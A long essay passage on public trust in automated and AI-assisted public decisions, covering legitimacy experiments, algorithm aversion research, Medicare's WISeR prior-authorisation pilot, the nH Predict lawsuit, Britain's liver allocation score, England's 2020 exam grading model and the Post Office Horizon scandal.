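In the bail scenario, a judge still makes the decision, at least formally. Starke and Lünich (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020) tested how much that formality matters. In April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, they showed 572 members of a German panel a text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. The panel consists of unpaid volunteers and is not representative, and 59% of these respondents had a tertiary education. Everybody saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians had decided on it, another that an AI system had decided alone, and a third that politicians had passed decisions suggested by the system.

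The researchers split legitimacy into three parts. *Input legitimacy* meant that people like the respondent had a say, *throughput legitimacy* meant that the process was fair and appropriate, and *output legitimacy* meant that the budget would achieve its goals and that the respondent accepted it.

On five-point scales, AI alone scored about half a point lower than politicians on giving people a say, and about a third of a point lower on fairness and on acceptance of the decision. Respondents also thought AI alone was less likely than politicians to achieve the budget's goals, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The mixed arrangement scored about as well as politicians on everything except giving people a say, where it scored between politicians and AI alone.

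The budget was the same in every group, so differences in spending cannot explain why people accepted it less from a machine. They may have been rejecting the machine's right to decide rather than its competence, although the result resembles algorithm aversion. Respondents considered even the politicians barely democratic, scoring them only 1.90 out of 5 on giving people a say, and they considered AI less democratic still.

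Respondents rated the mixed process 4.16 out of 5 for how automated it was, close to the 4.52 for AI alone. Yet they accepted its decision as readily as the politicians' own. A politician's approval apparently reassured them even when they thought the process was mostly automated. A government could use this effect whether it wants real human review or only the appearance of it. The contestability warning in the British experiment suggests that trust falls when people learn that the approval involved no real review.

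Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and other sources from 2011 to 2025 in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found a similar division. They conclude that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities and to be more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten their rights.

### Does opacity itself cause distrust?

The assessability warning in the British experiment combined opacity with other reasons for distrust. In the tax version, the manufacturer "stubbornly refuses" to disclose its data and rules, and critics claim that the system may favour the wealthy. In the welfare version, the suspected victims include single parents and minorities. Readers who lost trust may have been reacting to the company's behaviour or to the alleged discrimination. To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers would have to explain how a system works to one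 group, withhold that explanation from another, and change nothing else.

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports a Finnish experiment in which a representative sample of 3,245 citizens and 842 top-level public administrators judged automated decisions in child protection. The researchers varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion a human had over the decision. Transparency and human discretion both made the decisions seem more legitimate, with larger effects on administrators than on citizens. Officials who assume the public reacts as they do might therefore overestimate how much publishing an algorithm would make its decisions seem more legitimate to the public.

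Another experiment found no clear benefit from transparency. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people recruited through Prolific to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. A statistical model could help them, and everyone learned that it was wrong by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. Half of the groups also saw charts showing how temperature, wind, time of day and other factors each affected the model's prediction.

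Some participants had to choose between following the model exactly and ignoring it. Others could ignore it or follow it and change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The option to make changes significantly increased the number who chose the model. Showing participants the charts increased it only modestly, and that increase could have been due to chance. This comparison includes only 180 people because the other 100 could change the predictions freely and did not have to choose. A sample of that size can miss a small benefit, so the result does not show that transparency is useless.

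People who bet on bicycle rentals mainly want an accurate forecast, so the average error is most of what they need to know. But a parent under investigation by the child protection service wants to know what she is supposed to have done. Opacity is therefore likely to matter more in child protection, even if the model is equally accurate. The charts described the model in general, but such a parent needs a reason for her own case. In *Explaining why the computer says no*, explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did.

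### What polls find, by country and by task

Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25% of Europeans were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The Center for the Governance of Change, part of IE University in Spain, commissioned the survey.

In 2021 the same centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% of British respondents and 54% of Germans were against it. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it. These national figures are rough because the survey averaged only about 250 people per country.

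The 2019 and 2021 polls used different questions, so they don't show that Europeans' trust in AI doubled in two years. The 2019 question was about a machine that makes important decisions, and the 2021 question combined that idea with having fewer politicians. Because many voters would like fewer politicians whatever replaced them, the 2021 poll can't show how many people wanted the algorithm.

Attitudes also depend on the task. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, summarise earlier research in which Japanese residents trusted AI more with waste collection than with support for parents. In another study they cite, people trusted human officials more than machines to handle tax. The favourable description of AI in the British tax scenario raised trust, but only in comparison with a slow office.

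Bullock and colleagues also cite a finding that people prefer AI for general policies, which affect most of the population, and humans for specific services that a few individuals request. The German budget experiment doesn't fit this finding well, since the EU budget affects everybody and respondents still preferred politicians. The number of people affected may matter less than whether the task requires choosing whose interests come first, as dividing a budget does and collecting waste mostly doesn't.

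Much of the research cannot settle such questions because it is about AI in general. Of the 251 sources that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 99 were about AI in general, only 21 concerned public administration, and more than a quarter covered the United States. A person who says she trusts AI may be thinking of a chatbot that helps with her emails, so a benefits agency can learn very little from her answer.

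### Distrust of the machine or of the people who run it

People can prefer an algorithm to a politician while trusting neither. Suppose a man rates AI 4 out of 10 for trustworthiness and his members of parliament 2. He will tell a pollster that he would prefer the AI, and a newspaper may report that he trusts it. If a scandal lowered his rating of parliament to 1, he would prefer the AI more strongly but trust it no more than before.

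Asking about each party separately avoids this problem. Bullock and colleagues analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about trust in the government, in AI companies and in AI technology. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, including slowing its development or banning some systems, while those who trusted the companies or the technology more were less likely to support it. If all three answers reflected only how trusting a person is in general, they should have had the same relationship with support for regulation.

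The survey can't establish causation, but it does show why a single score for "trust in AI" is hard to use. One person may score low because they distrust the technology and want the government to restrain it, while another with the same score may fear what the government would do with AI and would hardly be comforted by giving officials more power over it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, suggests that support for state supervision of AI companies is common. Respondents judged policies whose features varied at random, a conjoint design that lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. They generally preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies, safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones, although the strength of these preferences varied between countries and areas of use. People who want the state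 to supervise AI companies may not want it to use AI on its own citizens.

The two kinds of distrust also affect each other. Biały and colleagues note that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. Most people can't examine a tax authority's software, but they know how the authority has treated them. The influence also runs the other way. In the British experiment, which measured trust in the government and not in AI, descriptions of a faulty system lowered that trust. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, citizens held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans.

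To separate distrust of AI from distrust of the agency using it, researchers could describe the same decision in four ways, varying whether the agency is trusted and whether it uses AI. If people objected to the AI only when the distrusted agency used it, better software would not help much.

### Why people sometimes prefer the algorithm

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people take advice from algorithms, and the best-known results seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. Most people who had not seen the model's forecasts were willing to bet on it. Those who had watched it make forecasts, some of them wrong, were much less willing, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

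In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

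These results are compatible because only Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail. People may therefore place considerable trust in a new government system at first, then lose it when the system's first mistakes become public, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. Distrust of Robodebt was different, because the scheme made errors that the earlier checks by officials would often have prevented.

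How people rate an algorithm also depends on what it is compared with. They rate it well against an anonymous stranger, a slow office or an unpopular parliament, and worse against their own judgement. When a poll or experiment leaves the alternative vague, respondents supply their own, so someone who imagines a patient caseworker will answer differently from someone who remembers spending three hours on the phone.

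Research cited by Bohlen and colleagues shows that people are also more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks, where they think a machine will miss what is particular about their situation, than for questions of fact. Nobody can check how much a country should spend on farming the way they can check a stranger's weight with a scale, so people who disagree about the spending need to accept that whoever decides has the right to do so.

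Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could alter its predictions slightly, a result that Bohlen and colleagues reproduced with bicycles. This finding may not fully apply to government, because in these experiments the person who adjusts the forecast also earns the bonus. In a benefits office, the official could adjust the score, but the claimant would bear the consequences. Giving officials this freedom might well make them like the system more, but there is little reason to expect the same of claimants, who have no control over the score unless they can persuade the official to change it.

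### What people say and what they do

The bicycle forecasters had some money at stake, but participants in the British and German experiments lost nothing by rejecting the AI. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to real systems. Nobody in their survey had waited weeks for a payment or been jailed overnight because of a risk score. The British participants read "Imagine that your country's tax administration works as follows", then answered questions about "this country". Some of them may have been rating the imaginary country, so the scores do not show that half a minute of reading changed anyone's lasting opinion of the British government.

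The experiment also could not test failure by success over time, because it gave people the benefits and the warnings together, within a few minutes. In real life, people might enjoy quick refunds for years before learning that nobody could audit the system. By then they might be angrier because the government had hidden this from them, or they might have got used to the system.

Scenarios also give participants information that an opaque government would not. Everyone who read about AI knew it was involved, and some read exactly what was wrong with it. A survey of Robodebt recipients before the scandal might have found confusion, or anger about a single debt, whereas a description of the averaging would have made them distrust the whole scheme. The experiments better predict how people will react when a system is exposed than how they feel while it is still obscure to them.

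Even if people report their distrust accurately, their answers would not show how they will act. A taxpayer can't switch to another tax office the way a customer who dislikes a shop's software can switch shops. She may distrust a demand for £200 and pay it anyway, because the time and worry of challenging it would be worse than losing the money. Another person may trust the office and appeal because he thinks it will correct an honest mistake. The number of appeals would therefore be a poor measure of distrust.

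An agency could learn more by introducing a system in randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest. It would need to record how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded, and ask a sample of those who did not appeal why they accepted the decision. More appeals in the automated offices could result from greater distrust, more errors, or a clearer letter about how to appeal.

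## Medicine: distrust of systems that ration care

When a health system refuses a treatment, the patient often can't tell whether somebody judged that she didn't need it or that it cost too much. Either could be a fair reason, since some operations do more harm than good and no budget pays for everything. But she needs to know which it was, because sending another scan could help if a reviewer doubts that she needs a back injection, but not if the reason is money.

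Most patients can't judge their own medical need the way a taxpayer can check a tax demand against her payslips, so they rely on experts who have interests of their own. A surgeon may earn money from the operation he recommends, and an insurer saves money by refusing to pay for it. Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* presents an extreme version of this suspicion, in which treatments are compulsory.

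### How Medicare's AI review works

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, pays for most treatments without prior approval. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of prior approval called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The official notice, CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), lists the treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS chose treatments with a record of waste or fraud and left out those that would be dangerous to delay.

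A doctor who plans one of these treatments sends a request, with records showing that the patient meets Medicare's existing coverage rules. The private technology company for that state reviews the request. The doctor may instead treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The company's software may approve a request by itself. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If she goes ahead without approval, Medicare will refuse the claim, and she can appeal.

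CMS lets the AI system approve care on its own but only recommend denials, which a clinician must check. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the check counts as human review only if the clinician has enough time and information, which the requirement doesn't guarantee.

CMS pays each company a share of the money that its refusals save. For every refused request that never leads to a paid claim, CMS starts with the average payment for such claims in the region over the previous 12 months. It reduces that amount by the percentage of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors used to refuse, then pays the company a percentage of the rest. The digital rights group EFF says this share can reach 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

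If a procedure costs Medicare $5,000 on average and the ordinary contractors used to refuse 3% of claims for it, a refusal that stands counts as a saving of $4,850. A company with a 20% share of the saving earns $970 for that refusal and nothing for an approval.

CMS anticipated the danger. It pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, takes the money back if the doctor wins an appeal, and cuts the pay of companies that score badly on accuracy and speed. But *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) cites CMS's reporting guide, under which low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. In the example, the worst score would still leave the company with $873.

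If a patient's doctor neither resubmits nor appeals a refused request, the company earns the same amount whether the treatment was useless or badly needed. This doesn't prove that any company refuses necessary care for money. But a patient who knows the payment formula has a reason for suspicion that an explanation of her own case can't fully remove, because a company with this incentive could give a plausible medical reason whether or not she needed the treatment.

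Paying doctors for each treatment creates the opposite incentive, and CMS has good evidence that it needs to check their claims. Average Medicare spending on each use of a skin substitute, a product for slow-healing wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to the research organisation KFF's figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. CMS also cites an earlier trial of prior approval for routine ambulance rides. An evaluation of that trial found no harm to patients' care or access to it, but if the reviewers worked on the usual terms for Medicare's contractors, they weren't paid for each refusal.

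The pay formula is a policy choice that doesn't depend on the software. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a government could use the same AI to minimise the time it takes to approve necessary treatment.

### What has happened since January 2026

CMS expected the companies to answer requests within three days. EFF, which sued CMS for its records in March, reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF opposes much about the programme and chooses which passages to highlight, but the records are the government's.

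CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies within three months of the launch. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes several of them. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS asked Virtix Health, in Washington state, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The official notice had promised doctors a detailed reason for every refusal. A blank letter hides the reason more completely than a learned model could, and a system without AI can produce one too.

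In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Its website for submitting requests was still not working on 5 February. Doctors complained that patients cried in pain while they waited, but some of those waits may have been caused by the faulty website rather than by the software's decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also traces some delays to the Ohio website and to a billing mismatch in Arizona.

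Some patients sought or considered care elsewhere because of the delay. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, an Oklahoma cattle farmer told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas for future treatment. A New Jersey patient with back pain had already gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval arrived.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. These figures are hard to judge alone because CMS picked treatments it thought doctors overused, so a careful reviewer might refuse many requests. An audit would have to establish how many of the refused requests met the coverage rules.

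The best evidence on the programme's effect is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of treatments that need no approval did not change significantly. This suggests that the approval requirement caused the fall, although CMS did not choose the states at random.

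The study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the extra paperwork, the delays or the pay formula, because they all began together. It also doesn't show whether patients lost useful care, which Neprash calls "the key question we can't yet answer". CMS could therefore report the 15% as waste prevented, while a patient still in pain could call it rationing.

The programme also has a legitimacy problem. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO answered that the change could affect decisions on claims, and so the rights of patients and doctors. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to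 repeal WISeR. A stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 left the programme running.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The public has learned more about WISeR from about half a year of records than three years of litigation have established about nH Predict, an older tool. UnitedHealth has used this software to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth is the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide many Americans' Medicare benefits.

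The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used AI in place of medical professionals to deny elderly people care it owed them. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg in May 2022. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the plaintiffs say that denials cost patients up to $70,000 and that the company disciplined or fired staff who departed from the AI's predictions.

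The lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to remain within 1% of the software's forecast. For a 20-day forecast, that is a margin of about five hours. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If STAT's report is right, employees had very little room to depart from the forecast.

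No court has yet ruled on whether these things happened. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to its customers, which a court could decide without deciding whether the predictions were accurate.

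In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. The plaintiffs may now seek evidence on how the tool works and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' judgement, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. Such delays are hard for patients in their eighties and nineties who are waiting for an explanation.

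### Britain's score for donor livers

Britain has too few donor livers, so someone has to ration them whatever the budget, and nobody makes money when a patient goes without. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced a national scheme that uses a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to help decide which patient should be offered a particular liver.

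The formula uses seven donor characteristics and a longer list of patient characteristics, such as age and type of liver disease. It predicts how much of the next five years the patient would live through with the transplant and how much without it. The score is the difference.

In an invented example, a woman of 30 would probably live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a benefit of 1.1 years. A man of 65 would live 1.5 years without one and 4.2 with one, a benefit of 2.7 years, so he ranks higher. The woman might live another 40 years with a new liver, but the score counts only the first five.

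After the scheme began, donor livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. Death rates became more equal across age groups, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. These results support opposite complaints, and no statistical test can settle which is right. Older patients could argue that the previous arrangement had let too many of them die, while younger patients could argue that someone who dies at 30 loses more years of life than someone who dies at 65.

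Doctors have also questioned the calculation itself. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2023) argued for transparent algorithms that patients and clinicians can understand. When NHS Blood and Transplant staff had earlier tried to update the formula with newer data, "some unexpected results occurred", according to the organisation's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). It introduced new estimates in October 2022. Seven months later, it set one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero for patients without cancer, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. This correction was possible because the formula has separate factors that a committee can discuss, but it could also move a patient up or down the ranking without any change in her health.

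The health service defends the scheme mainly by its results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not suffer. It adds that monitoring continues, so that staff can investigate signs that the scheme disadvantages some patients. These results are a strong reply to anyone who says that the scheme doesn't work, but they are less of an answer to the young, who object to how it defines success.

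In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups call for independent experts to review the algorithm and for the health service to present it openly, because the weight of each factor is unclear. These requests are more modest than asking for a new formula. The groups fear that secrecy will spread false stories about who loses out and damage patients' trust in their own doctors, who have to deliver the bad news even though they didn't choose the weights.

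### Why patients resist medical AI

Studies usually find that people prefer a human doctor even when a machine is just as good. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments in which people were less likely to use automated care, would pay less for it, and gave less attention to differences in performance when the provider was a machine.

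Longoni and colleagues traced much of this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat patients as average cases and miss what is particular to them. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

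Critics who reanalysed the data found that people clearly preferred the machine when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They see dislike of machines as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance. If they are right, a good enough record can outweigh that dislike, provided that patients see the record.

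*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a second cause, found in experiments with 2,699 people. People regard an algorithm as a black box but think, largely wrongly, that they understand how a doctor decides. Most patients could not say how a dermatologist distinguishes a harmless mole from a cancer, but watching her examine the mole makes them feel that they understand.

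Part of the preference for human doctors therefore rests on an illusion, and briefly explaining how the algorithm works might reduce that preference. This would be fair if the explanation were accurate. But a company could also use a reassuring paragraph to make patients feel they understand a system when they don't, giving them the same false confidence in the machine that they already have in the doctor.

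These experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who now ask chatbots about their health may have become less wary. They also concern machines that diagnose or treat, whose mistakes nobody wants, whereas WISeR's software is used on the payer's behalf. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that a clinician's involvement should reassure people, yet WISeR requires a clinician for every refusal and has still provoked lawsuits, complaints and a vote in the Senate. Personalised care would not answer the objection either if patients suspect that the reviewer profits from refusing care.

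### When the opaque system saves more lives

A defender of opaque systems can argue that saving lives matters more than explaining decisions. Suppose 100 people a year die on a waiting list that uses a score everyone can understand, and replacing the score with a model nobody understands would reduce that to 80. Keeping the score would mean 20 more deaths a year, and few of those 20 people would have preferred it just because they could understand it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

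This argument is persuasive where somebody can check the results. If software flags a mole as cancerous, a pathologist can examine the tissue. After enough cases, a hospital will know how often the software is right, even without an explanation of the model's reasoning.

Rationing is harder to check because nobody can observe how long a patient who received a liver would have lived without it. Half of her score therefore always remains a prediction. Researchers can still get good evidence about the scheme as a whole by counting deaths, as Allen and colleagues did. WISeR would be accurate if the treatments people lost were unnecessary, but nobody has yet shown that they were.

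A model's accuracy also can't justify the choice of what it predicts. A model could predict five-year survival perfectly and still direct livers to patients who would gain fewer total years of life than others. Whether to count years beyond the fifth is a question of fairness that better predictions don't settle.

A health service could reasonably keep a model it can't explain if the model saves more lives. It could still publish what the model predicts and over how many years, how each age group fares, and how the service pays the system's operator. A patient could use those facts to judge whether a refusal is likely to reflect her health or a budget.

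## Who is blamed when the machine fails

A patient whose treatment Medicare refuses can blame the software, the company that runs it or the agency that hired the company. She usually can't tell which is at fault, and more powerful people can try to shift the blame. In England in 2020, the prime minister blamed a computer model for bad exam grades. The British Post Office had instead spent years blaming the people who ran its branches for losses that existed only in its software.

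### England's exam grades and the "mutant algorithm"

In spring 2020 the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, including A levels, which largely decide who gets into which university. Teachers instead proposed a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. The proposed grades were more generous than past results. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, so the exam boards adjusted the grades with a statistical model.

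According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, the model started from the grades that previous students at the school had received in the subject. It raised or lowered that distribution if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the rankings. The grade a teacher had proposed affected the result only in small classes.

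FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) describes a school where 12.5% of earlier students had received the top grade, A*. The model reduced that to 5.71%. In a class of 35, that would mean two A*s instead of about four, so the student ranked third would not get one however well she might have done in an exam. The model also predicted that 2.3% of students would fail, although nobody had failed in earlier years.

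About 39% of the A-level grades released on 13 August were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested, and some chanted against the algorithm outside the education department in London. Four days later the government let every student keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. Ofqual later conceded that the calculated grades "did not command public confidence".

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, then told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) reports. The model had done what Williamson asked, which was to keep grades in line with the past, whereas "mutant" implies a change that nobody intended. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) makes this point against both the protesters and the politicians,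 who had complained that the algorithm got it wrong.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described this manoeuvre long before, in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), which lists four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible, which she called the problem of "many hands". Developers treat bugs as unavoidable. Companies own software without accepting liability for it. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, describes as shifting blame to computers "as if they were moral actors". Johnson's phrase blamed the computer and also presented the failure as a bug.

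Critics had warned about the model before results day. In a document that John Dickens published in Schools Week (2021) after a freedom of information request, one critic objected that judging students on their schools' past results risked making inequality "baked into the system". *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, an article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, predicted that the model would overrule perhaps 30% of the grades teachers submitted, an estimate that proved too low.

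Ofqual had a partial answer to the complaint about inequality. Its *Annex Q* (2020) found that the model had adjusted grades by similar amounts across social groups. At A and A*, the model had cut the grades of better-off students slightly more, though the pattern was reversed at lower grades. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the model had simply marked down the poor, but it does not help a brilliant student at a school with weak past results. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concluded that appeals after results day had been essential because the model might be unreliable for some students.

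Two officials lost their jobs. Sally Collier, who ran Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's speech. The department then said its most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, would leave because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership", according to The Canary. Williamson stayed in office for another year. He denied forcing Collier out, as The London Economic reports, but Labour accused ministers of using the regulator as a "fall guy", according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson claims A-Level and GCSE results crisis was caused by*. Collier deserved some of the blame, since Ofqual had overseen the model, but Williamson had set the model's target and could have dropped the model before results day.

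### Horizon: blaming people for the software's errors

Johnson could blame the model because the government had already abandoned it. The Post Office still depended on Horizon, its accounting software, and defended it for about two decades.

Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, reached every post office in Britain between about September 1999 and early 2002. It was ordinary software with no learned model. Postmasters, who ran most branches under contract, entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. If a bug recorded £2,000 of takings twice, the branch would appear £2,000 short, and recounting the cash would not reveal the mistake because it was in Horizon's figure.

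The Post Office treated such shortfalls as real losses and made postmasters repay them. In England and Wales, from 2000 until the autumn of 2013, it also prosecuted people itself, which made it the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Between 50 and 60 others, and possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted, though many of their neighbours still shunned them.

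Many of the accused faced charges of both theft and false accounting. Williams thinks their lawyers often advised them to admit false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant prison. This was sensible advice for someone who could not prove that the missing money had never existed. But the guilty plea ended the case before anyone tested Horizon's figures in court, and the Post Office counted it as another postmaster's crime rather than a possible software error.

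About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Some had gone to prison or lost their businesses, and others had repaid small sums. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon's false shortfalls. Williams could not make a definite finding about what caused those deaths, but he considers the connection a real possibility.

The law made Horizon harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's records in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, decided that this rule "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. Courts now presume that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always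 right" unless someone can show otherwise.

The practical case for the presumption is that prosecutors use computer records in a great many trials, and proving that every system involved was sound would slow them all down. But it places the first burden on the defendant, and a postmaster could not examine Horizon's code or Fujitsu's records of its faults. The government asked in January 2025 whether the rule was still fit for purpose. By September 2026 it had not published its promised summary of the answers.

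People at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew more about Horizon's faults than the courts did. Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Williams is satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew this or should have known it, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters started complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and many have since said that helpline staff told them nobody else had the problem.

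The subpostmasters formed an organisation in 2009, and about 555 of them eventually sued. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. But in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. In 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous, Parliament overturned about 900 convictions at once.

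The Post Office has been less accommodating about software that predates Horizon. In May 2026 it confirmed that it would contest appeals by people convicted on evidence from these earlier systems, including one called Capture. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions too. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* quotes him explaining that the Post Office, as the original prosecutor, must follow the rules of the courts.

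### The moral crumple zone at Three Mile Island

The postmasters whose accounts showed false shortfalls had done nothing wrong. Blame is harder to judge when the person nearest the machine made a mistake that a better design would have prevented.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can be blamed for failures even though they had only limited control over what the system did. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The blamed operator instead protects the reputation of the technology.

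One of her cases is the partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a federally regulated nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

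The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they inferred the amount from another tank, which stayed full. Amid many alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

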